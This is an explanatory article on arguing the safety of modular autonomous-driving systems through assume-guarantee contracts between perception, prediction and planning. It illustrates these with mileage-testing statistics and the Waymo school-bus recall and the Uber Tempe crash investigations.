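# Combining safety guarantees for perception, prediction and planning in autonomous driving

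## Why a driving system's safety is argued in parts

An automated driving system combines sensors, computers and software to drive a vehicle without a human driver. Most divide the work among modules, each with a defined input and output. Perception identifies what is around the vehicle, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, and planning chooses a path and a speed. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this modular design as the current state of the art, with machine learning doing a growing share of the work inside each module.

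Engineers usually test the modules separately. A perception team counts the pedestrians its software missed in a set of labelled images. A prediction team measures the distance between where its software predicted people would go and where they went. Regulators and passengers want to know the crash rate, which neither test measures. Inferring a crash rate from these results requires an argument, which can be wrong even when every test result is correct.

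### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h along a street with a van parked on the right. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, twelve metres ahead of the car.

Perception receives camera images, distance measurements from radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses), and an estimate of the car's own motion. It outputs a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and type, often with a map of the free space on the road. In one example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the first images show only a shoulder and a leg past the van's bumper. Perception may miss the pedestrian or merge the leg into the van's outline. If it detects the pedestrian correctly, the list includes a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, moving into the lane at walking pace.

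Prediction receives that list and a map of the road. It passes on several possible futures with a probability for each, such as an 80% chance that the pedestrian keeps walking and a 20% chance that she stops at the edge of the van. It produces no forecast for a person missing from the list.

Planning uses the objects, the forecasts and the route to produce a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. A controller then turns the trajectory into steering and braking. In this case the trajectory is a hard stop.

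The chain then runs again, many times a second, and each time the car's last action has changed the situation. The car is slower and closer, its cameras have a different angle on the gap behind the van, and the pedestrian may have noticed the car and frozen. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. Recorded drives are therefore of limited use for testing a planner, because the pedestrian in a recording reacted to the car that made the recording, which may have braked earlier or later than the one under test.

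Suppose the car starts braking 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appears and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h it stops in about 7.5 metres, well short of her. From 50 km/h it would need about 18 metres and would hit her at roughly 33 km/h. Perception performs identically in both cases, and the outcomes differ because of the speed that planning chose before she appeared.

Something close to this scene happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. A nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near her school and ran across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. A driverless Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, and she had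 minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) when it hit her. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

These are the company's own figures, and even at face value they mostly concern detection and braking, since the comparison takes the situation as given, presumably including the approach speed. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars about (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). That question is more about planning than detection.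 Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a very similar street, where the road ahead is clear as far as perception can establish, but school has just let out, children may cross between the parked vehicles, and driving at the speed limit may be too fast.

### Stating what to prove

"Safe" has no definite meaning for a vehicle until someone states where it will drive and how much harm is acceptable. The operational design domain defines where it will drive, as the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed the system. A domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, without snow. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The NTSB explains that a Level 4 system handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions.

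The vehicle-level target is the highest acceptable rate of crashes or harm for the whole vehicle, per hour or per kilometre. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, write it as $E[H] < \varepsilon$, where $E[H]$ is the expected harm over a unit of distance or time and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that somebody has to choose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. Its top-level claim is that the vehicle meets its target, and the levels below give the reasons, down to individual test results.

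Part of a safety case deals with things that break, such as a camera that goes dark or a short circuit in the brake controller. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the international standard for hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. But the car can also hit the pedestrian behind the van when nothing has broken, because a network fed by a working camera can fail to recognise a partly hidden person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards, where the specification or performance of a working system is not good enough for the situation. In an analogy that Vaicenavicius and colleagues admit is simplistic, ISO 21448 governs the safety of the driver, and ISO 26262 governs the safety of the more traditional electronics. Misjudgement by a working system is harder to quantify, because no parts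 catalogue lists how often a network misses a partly hidden pedestrian.

### Testing the whole vehicle

The most direct evidence about a vehicle's crash rate comes from driving it and counting crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving that takes.

Let $p$ be the rate of failures per mile that the developer wants to rule out. If the true rate were $p$, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the developer must drive until a clean record would be a stroke of luck with a probability of only 5%:

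$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $p$ is 0.0000000109 and $n$ is about 275 million miles. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That distance is a minimum, because it assumes the vehicle kills nobody during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. The distances are manageable for more common events. Showing that a vehicle does no worse than the human rate takes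 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Driving the whole vehicle is therefore a reasonable way to measure minor crashes, but not deaths.

The human rate of 1.09 covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all US roads. The benchmark for a system confined to certain city streets should be the human rate on those streets. Kalra and Paddock point out that the number of miles required changes with the benchmark.

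Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week by that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years, which is long but no longer unrealistic. But the formula also requires $p$ to describe a single system that stays the same for the whole distance, and driving software changes during that time.

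On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a software release that changed how its system predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction, and the car drove on past the bus. The sensors worked throughout. The resulting recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

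None of the first 100 million miles could have revealed this behaviour, because it first appeared in the new release. Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that after a change to most modules, validation of the whole vehicle in principle starts again from zero. Eleven weeks passed between the August release and the start of the corrective one on 5 November, which is 22 million miles at two million miles a week. By the 3/p rule, that distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below 13.6 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human figure. Starting from zero is surely too pessimistic, since most of the software carries over between releases. But to judge how much of the old evidence still counts, an engineer has to know which part changed and what depends on it, and this cannot be worked out from total mileage.

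Old evidence can lose value even when the software has not changed. A fleet may gather its miles in dry weather and then face its first wet winter, or drive through the summer holidays and then face the first week of school. This difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered the evidence and those in which the system drives is called distribution shift.

### What arguing in parts offers

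Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a deliberately simple system to show what the alternative could save. A car drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects. It hits an object only if there is one in the road and perception fails to report in time that it is close enough to brake for. The collision rate per kilometre is therefore at most the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability of such a perception failure.

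To meet a target of one collision per million kilometres, it is enough to show that the road has fewer than one object per 1,000 km and that perception fails on fewer than one object in 1,000. If the true values are half of those limits, about 16,000 test detections and 26,500 km of road observations will usually be enough to establish both at a combined confidence of 90%. Testing the whole vehicle to the same confidence would take 2.3 million km without a collision, about 87 times the distance. The road observations can be made without the automated car, since any reliable count of objects will do.

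The reduction in data depends on the example being simple. There are no pedestrians, and the calculation treats unnecessary braking as harmless, which is not true when another car is following. But on real roads too, a rare event is often a combination of less rare events, which engineers can measure with far less data.

Arguing safety in parts also lets a developer reuse evidence. If the developer replaces the perception software, the count of objects on the road remains valid, and only the detection tests need repeating. Ullrich and colleagues describe the same advantage for modular systems in general: with fixed interfaces between modules, a team can update one module without assuring the entire system again, provided that the module meets its specification.

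Faults should also be easier to trace. In the school bus case, Waymo's engineers had identified the behaviour within about a month of the first known event and linked it to the change in prediction. But tracing the fault to one module did not stop cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The inquiry has yet to establish the cause of the later incidents, which may be a different one.

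### Where the argument can break

A safety argument made in parts needs the parts to fit together, and in the school bus case two of them stopped fitting. The feature for not obstructing buses had apparently caused no such trouble with the old predictions. It relied on some property of them that either nobody had written down or nobody checked when the prediction method changed. Such assumptions are hard to find because each module can pass its own tests while the combination fails. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues at the British driving software company Five argue in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) that reliable components are not sufficient for a safe system, and that developers need to study how realistic component errors interact. Closer coupling between modules makes the problem worse. Ullrich and colleagues note that designers increasingly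 let prediction and planning influence each other, because what a pedestrian will do depends partly on what the car does. Assuring these modules one at a time is then not enough, because their circular reasoning can produce bad driving even when every value passed between them is within its permitted range.

Multiplying failure rates understates the risk when errors tend to occur together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But if one miss in ten has a cause that blinds both sensors, such as thick fog, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference. Errors can also be linked over time. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in one image will probably do so in the next, so ten images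 are not ten independent chances of detection. Vaicenavicius and colleagues account for this by assuming the worst possible dependence between successive images, which makes their estimate more pessimistic.

Some newer systems replace separate modules with an end-to-end driving model, a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or a control command. Ullrich and colleagues observe that such designs lack the layer at which engineers could validate modules one by one. If a car with this design fails to brake for the pedestrian behind the van, engineers may have no list of objects to check for whether the system detected her.

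## Deciding what each module must promise the next

Engineers can write a contract for each module to record what the modules need from each other, such as the property that Waymo's school bus feature relied on. They can then check on paper whether the contracts fit together.

### Contracts and the rule for joining them

A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what a module assumes about its surroundings and $G$ is what it guarantees if that assumption holds. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) set out an early general theory of such pairs, calling the two parts "assumptions" and "promises". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares the content of a contract to that of a component's datasheet.

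A module satisfies its contract if $A \Rightarrow G$ ("the assumption $A$ implies the guarantee $G$") is true of everything it does. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a perception module whose contract assumes daylight satisfies the contract at night even if it misses every pedestrian. The guarantee can't be relied on until someone shows that the assumption holds where the car drives.

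Contracts also give engineers a test for replacing one module with another. A new contract refines an old one if

$$A_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{new}} \quad\text{and}\quad (A_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow G_{\text{new}}) \Rightarrow (A_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow G_{\text{old}})$$

A new module refines the old one if it works wherever the old one did and guarantees at least as much there. Suppose the old perception module assumes daylight and guarantees a report within 0.3 seconds. A replacement that also works at dusk and reports within 0.2 seconds refines it, so any argument about the planner still holds. A replacement that reports within 0.2 seconds only when the car is below 50 km/h does not refine it, because it adds an assumption about speed. Average accuracy is not part of the test. A new prediction model can be more accurate overall and still lose a property that another feature relied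 on, which is probably what happened with the school buses.

The rule for joining two modules uses a triple $\langle A, M, P\rangle$. It means that whenever module $M$ is part of a system in which $A$ holds, property $P$ holds too. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest version:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

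If $M_1$ guarantees $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ guarantees $A$ unconditionally, then the two running together guarantee $P$.

On the street with the parked van, let $M_1$ be the planner, the brakes and the car, and let $M_2$ be the sensors and the perception software. To keep the example short, the planner brakes hard for any pedestrian in the lane and doesn't use forecasts. $P$ is the property that, at up to 30 km/h, the car stops before it reaches any pedestrian who comes into view in its lane at least 10 metres ahead. $A$ is the assumption that every pedestrian within braking distance is on the object list within 0.3 seconds of coming into view, and stays on it.

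The earlier example allowed 0.3 seconds between her appearance and the start of braking. Suppose instead that perception alone may take 0.3 seconds, and planning and the brakes take another 0.2. At 30 km/h the car covers 4.2 metres in that half second and 5.0 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. It stops in 9.1 metres, so $M_1$ guarantees $P$ whenever $A$ holds.

That leaves perception, and no camera can guarantee $A$ unconditionally. Engineers have to replace the assumption "true" with a condition $E$, such as daylight, clean lenses and no fog. The conclusion then also depends on $E$, so the whole car guarantees $P$ only where $E$ holds. If the operational design domain includes foggy mornings, the argument does not cover them.

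### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian" in pixels

To prove mathematically that perception guarantees $A$, an engineer would have to show that the network outputs a pedestrian for every image that contains one. The condition "contains a pedestrian" would have to be a formula over pixel values, of which a two-megapixel colour image has about six million. It would have to cover people in raincoats, people carrying ladders, and the shoulder and leg behind the van. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why developers train networks on labelled examples. The examples specify the right answer only for the images in the data set.

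The size of the network is another obstacle. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that methods for proving properties of neural networks work only on fairly small ones and cover only part of the possible inputs. Even a successful proof would describe the network's behaviour around certain images, and it is unclear how to derive a statement about the vehicle from that.

The way around this is to leave the pixels out. The rest of the system determines which perception errors cause harm, so engineers can start there and work backwards to the weakest assumption, meaning the least that perception has to deliver for the vehicle to be safe. In the van example this takes one line of algebra. If the pedestrian appears at distance $d$, the car drives at speed $v$ and brakes at rate $a$, and planning and brakes take time $t_p$, then perception may take at most

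$$t_{\max} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a} - t_p$$

With $d$ at 12 metres and the other values as before, perception has 0.64 seconds at 30 km/h, 0.34 at 35 km/h and 0.09 at 40 km/h. At 50 km/h the result is negative, so even a perfect perception module could not prevent the collision. The planner's requirement of 0.3 seconds is therefore stricter than necessary at 30 km/h and does not help at 50 km/h.

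### Deriving the assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this backward calculation for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, takes a camera image and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

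They first separated the controller and the aircraft's motion, which standard tools can analyse, from the camera and the network. They divided distance and heading into three ranges each, which turned the controller and motion into a finite model with 99 states. With perfect perception, the model never reached an unsafe state. This check is worth doing first because it catches controller faults that better perception would not fix.

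Then they let the network's output take any value, however wrong. An algorithm finds the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, works backwards to find every state from which no later output could prevent this, and deletes them all. When several true positions fit the same sequence of outputs, the algorithm counts the sequence as unsafe if any of those positions leads to an accident. A network is safe in this model if and only if it produces only the output sequences that remain.

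The resulting assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model it came from. When distance is divided into 101 ranges instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

A second version of the assumption, which refers to true positions as well as estimated ones, gives requirements for single images. Suppose the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right. Of the nine possible outputs, three are acceptable: the correct one, one that puts the aircraft near the centre with the correct heading, and one with the correct position and a roughly straight heading. All three make the controller steer left. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to measure how often the network confuses the ranges. By their figures, which treat errors in position and heading as independent, its output in this situation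 is fully correct about 31% of the time and acceptable about 74% of the time. An accuracy score would count the harmless errors (about 43% of outputs) and the harmful ones (about 26%) equally as failures.

The method does not prove that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible, and suggest using the assumption for testing and training, or as a monitor that aborts the run when the network's outputs leave the permitted sequences. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to be stricter than the requirements for labelled images. In their model it always keeps the aircraft safe, but the probability that it aborts approaches 100% as runs get longer, though more slowly when the network is more accurate.

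A road is harder than a taxiway in several ways. TaxiNet estimates two numbers, while a car's perception outputs a list of objects whose length changes from moment to moment, and its worst error is a missing entry. There are also far more states. If each of ten road users could be in only 303 states, the number of outputs in the finest version of TaxiNet, they would have about $6 \times 10^{24}$ combinations. The aircraft's controller is a table of a few lines, whereas a car's planner may be a large optimisation program or a learned network. The model would also need assumptions about people, because pedestrians react to cars, whereas a taxiway's centre line does not react to the aircraft.

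It would also need a forecast between perception and planning. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave systems with several learned components to future work. Their principle of judging a perception error by what it makes the vehicle do still applies, and the perception contracts in later work also build on it. However, the derived assumption is specific to one controller, so a developer who changes the planner has to derive it again, even if perception stays the same.

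### When two guarantees depend on each other

In the basic rule, perception supports the planner without depending on it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that the rule does not support circular reasoning. But perception in a moving car does depend on planning. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle speed, along with weather and time of day, among the factors that affect the quality of perception. Ullrich and colleagues also describe some recent designs that save computing time by using an analysis of the traffic situation to direct perception towards what matters.

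A more realistic pair of contracts would therefore make each module's guarantee depend on the other's. Perception guarantees correct reports if the car stays below 35 km/h. The planner, which sets its speed by how much clear road perception reports, guarantees to stay below 35 km/h if the reports are correct. Together, these contracts guarantee neither correct reports nor a speed below 35 km/h. A car doing 60 km/h with faulty perception satisfies both, because each contract requires something only when its assumption is true, and here both assumptions are false.

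Induction over time can resolve this circularity. Suppose perception is correct in the current processing cycle as long as the car's speed was moderate in every cycle up to the previous one. The car starts from a standstill with working sensors, so the first report is correct and the planner chooses a moderate speed. That makes the next report correct, and so on. Each module can fail only if the other has already failed, so neither can fail first. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this use of induction to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981.

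Abadi and Lamport explain in *Conjoining Specifications* that a contract of the form "$E$ implies $M$" is too weak for this, because it allows a system to break its guarantee $M$ first if its environment breaks the assumption $E$ later. They instead require $M$ to stay true at least one step longer than $E$. In the car, perception must therefore still be correct for one cycle after the planner first exceeds 35 km/h.

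That extra step is missing if two modules settle their outputs together within the same cycle, as they may in designs that predict and plan jointly. In continuous time the difficulty is subtler. Take two quantities that start at zero, each growing at a rate equal to the square root of the other:

$$\dot{x} = \sqrt{y}, \qquad \dot{y} = \sqrt{x}, \qquad x(0) = y(0) = 0$$

Each stays at zero for as long as the other does. But $x = y = t^2/4$ also solves the equations, so both can leave zero at the same moment. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns of circular reasoning in systems of this kind, whose rates of change can vary without limit near a point. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2018), in *On the Composition of Discrete and Continuous-time Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Invariance*, show that a weak form of satisfaction is enough when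 modules form a one-way chain. With feedback, their result requires a strong form, in which the guarantee holds for longer than the assumption.

Induction also fails for guarantees that something will happen "eventually". Suppose perception guarantees that it will eventually identify an object if the car eventually slows down, and the planner guarantees that it will eventually slow the car if perception eventually identifies the object. Each can wait for the other for ever without breaking its contract at any moment. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes this problem and mentions special proof rules that avoid it. For a car, it is simpler to set a deadline. If a module breaks a guarantee to act "within 0.3 seconds", it does so at a definite moment, so induction applies.

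The last practical weakness is that each step of the induction needs the one before it to have succeeded. If perception runs ten times a second and fails in one cycle in a million, the induction will fail about once every 28 hours of driving. After that, neither guarantee applies, and the argument doesn't show that the car will return to a state in which they do. Engineers have to show separately that it recovers, or use probabilistic contracts, which specify a failure rate instead of requiring a guarantee to hold always.

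### The crash in Tempe

A system without circular dependencies can also fail at the interface between two modules. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

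The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor failure. The simple contract in the van example requires perception to list every pedestrian in time. Perception largely met that requirement here, but it never classed her as a pedestrian.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the record of where the object had been, and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever perception changed an object's class, prediction stopped using the history from before the change. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

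| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
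| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The path of a person walking steadily across a road is easy to predict. The system recorded the positions it needed to predict the pedestrian's path, but stopped using them each time it changed her classification. When a classification lasted for a few tenths of a second, the prediction module evidently gave less weight to the short new history than to the goal, and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The planner detected no conflict until she was partly in the car's lane, and then planned to steer around her as a stationary object.

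Going by the recorded speeds, the car was still just under 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Stopping within the system's own braking limits would have taken about 42 metres. By the time the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop the car within those limits.

### The contract that was missing

Prediction needed a continuous history for each object. The history was usable only while the class stayed the same, and perception gave no guarantee of a stable class. Written out, the missing contracts might look like this:

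| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | At least one working sensor has the object in view | One entry per physical object, with all its positions since detection, whatever happens to its class |
| Prediction | Perception's guarantee | For each object with at least 0.5 seconds of positions, one forecast in which it keeps its measured velocity, whatever its class |
| Planning | Prediction's guarantee | The car can stop, within its braking limits, before it meets an object on any forecast path |

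The contract for prediction matters as much as the one for perception. A long tracking history would have helped little if the software had still assumed that anything classified as a vehicle follows its lane. Under these contracts, half a second after the lidar first detected the pedestrian, one forecast would have shown her walking into the car's path. The car would then have been about 90 metres away.

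An engineer could test each line separately, for example by replaying recorded drives and randomly switching the objects' classes. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, some 560,000 miles, and no one had fixed the problem. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

Under such a contract, a planner that must respect a constant-velocity forecast for every object will sometimes brake needlessly for people who are about to stop at the kerb. Uber was already worried about needless braking. When its system detected an emergency, meaning one that called for braking harder or more abruptly than its limits allowed, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If a collision was still unavoidable within the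 limits after the second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

This design's contracts included an assumption about the human operator, that she was watching the road and would brake, but nothing in the car ensured this. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. A better contract between perception and prediction would have removed the need for her to intervene, but its absence is only part of the explanation for the crash.

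Uber had also switched off the SUV's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The other was that the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one, which was again a missing agreement at an interface. Volvo, the SUV's manufacturer, later ran simulations that assumed ideal sensors, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

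### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

The mismatch in Tempe is easy to see afterwards, but software can find some mismatches in advance if someone has written the contracts in a formal language. Narter and colleagues extended a tool called Pacti to combine contracts that include statements about time, such as what must always hold and what must keep recurring.

Their example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor module sets the speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle. It classifies an obstacle within 10 metres as urgent, issues a warning between 10 and 15 metres, and classifies the road as clear beyond that. When the road is clear, it may command a speed in metres per second as low as a tenth of the distance in metres. The vehicle module, when commanded to move, accepts only speeds of at least 2 metres per second. If the nearest obstacle is 16 metres away,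 the supervisor may command 1.6 metres per second, which the vehicle module's contract does not cover.

This problem appears in neither contract. When Pacti combined them, it produced a new requirement on the surroundings, that the nearest obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear. Since the supervisor classifies everything beyond 15 metres as clear, the requirement rules out obstacles between 15 and 20 metres away. Nobody can guarantee that on a real road, so a designer who saw this result would have to change one of the modules.

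Pacti can also work in the other direction. Given a target for the whole system and the vehicle's contract, it computed what any supervisor must satisfy, including that the commanded speed be at most the distance minus 1.5. This resembles the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, except that it yields a complete contract for the missing part. Both computations together took less than a second.

The example is small, with speeds up to 6 metres per second and mostly illustrative numbers, and it treats the measured distance as correct. Computing time could become a problem for larger systems. In one family of test problems, those with two internal variables to eliminate took 0.06 seconds, those with six took 27 seconds, and those with eight took more than ten minutes. The tool can also only combine what people have written down. It would have caught the Tempe mismatch if somebody had stated that prediction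 needs an unbroken history.

Research papers are a poor guide to what such statements should contain. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) catalogues 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for certain starting conditions, which are the first step in an inductive argument. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks at all. The survey covers academic work on control, verification and runtime assurance, so companies may keep better records internally. It also leaves out research on how people interact with such systems, which would cover assumptions like Uber's about its operator.

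Li and colleagues want authors to state how much a guarantee depends on the starting conditions, and to describe and test their assumptions about sensing. They see an assumption as the link between a proof about a model and a fact about a real system, so they insist that it be falsifiable. "No distribution shift" meets this requirement because engineers can compare data from the road with the data used in development, whereas "the environment behaves reasonably" does not.

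In a development project, much of the knowledge about assumptions is in people's heads. Schubert and colleagues worked on a German research project that further developed four prototype vehicles from an earlier project, and they report that it was often unclear who needed which information about the interfaces. They propose that safety engineers work down from the hazards while the specialists for each function work up from its known failures, with a coordinator to record what they agree. An interface document should specify what data the modules exchange, what the data mean and when they arrive. Uber's modules exchanged data without trouble, but there was no agreement on what a change of class meant.

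A safety engineer would like the document to include some quantities that a moving car cannot observe. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, the critical quantity is the probability that perception misses a pedestrian using a crosswalk. The car cannot measure this directly because it has no record of the people it has missed. The perception specialists can offer substitutes, such as the network's uncertainty estimate, the weather and the time of day.

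## Getting evidence that perception keeps its promise

Developers can use labelled recordings to count the pedestrians that a car missed, which the car cannot do while driving. The result is usually an average, such as the share of pedestrians that the network found, which can hide the errors that matter most for planning.

Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians walking into the car's path, each in 100 images taken at ten a second. Two networks each miss the pedestrian in 1% of the 100,000 images. Network A's misses are isolated single images, and the tracking software bridges these gaps. Network B misses 100 of the pedestrians in their first ten images, which span one second. The contract in the van example allowed perception 0.3 seconds. Network A meets it for every pedestrian and network B violates it for one in ten, although their average accuracy is the same.

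*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes perception errors as patterns over a stretch of driving. One pattern covers drives in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of images. The paper pairs each pattern with a traffic situation in which it would lead to a crash. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern consists of the misses and position errors that would make the car turn in front of an oncoming vehicle. Engineers have to find these patterns by analysis and experiment and show that their list is complete, because a test can only count the patterns on the list.

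### A small error in the wrong direction

Position errors raise the same problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology company Mobileye, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formal rules for keeping safe distances and responding to danger. They also discuss how accurate perception has to be. In their example, a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a stopped vehicle stands 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must immediately start braking at 3 metres per second squared or more. If it is at the side of the road, no strong braking is needed. A position error of 5 metres, less than 3.5% of the distance, can make one case look like the other.

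Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose judging perception by the quality of the resulting decision. Let $s$ be the true situation, $x$ the sensor data and $\hat s(x)$ the situation that perception reports. The planner gives each action $a$ a score $Q(s,a)$ and picks the action $\pi(s)$ with the highest score. Perception is "probably approximately correct" if

$$\Pr_{(x,s)\sim D}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(\hat s(x))) \ge Q(s,\pi(s)) - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

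In words, when situations and sensor data are drawn from the distribution $D$, the action chosen from the reported situation is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, except with probability $\delta$. A developer can set several pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to require that large mistakes be rarer than small ones.

To connect this definition to measurements, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure sideways position in lane widths and distance along the lane as a percentage. They assume that any action's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of error. They show in a lemma that perception is probably approximately correct if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon/L$.

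That limit should be halved to $\varepsilon/(2L)$. An error of $\varepsilon/L$ can lower the apparent score of the best action by $\varepsilon$ and raise that of a worse action by $\varepsilon$, so the planner may choose an action that is $2\varepsilon$ worse.

If $L$ is 10 points and a loss of 1 point is acceptable, the permitted error is 0.05. That is 17.5 centimetres sideways in a lane 3.5 metres wide, but 7.5 metres along the lane at a distance of 150 metres. An error of 5 metres along the lane is therefore within the limit, while the same error sideways is 1.4 lane widths, almost 30 times the limit.

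The lemma works best for planners whose scores change gradually. A planner that heavily penalises collisions has scores that change abruptly near the edge of the lane, which makes $L$ large and the permitted error tiny. The limit on error also applies only to measurements. A missed pedestrian has no measured position, so the miss has to count towards $\delta$. Mobileye's planner decides every 100 milliseconds, so even a $\delta$ of 0.001 would allow an average of 36 bad decisions an hour.

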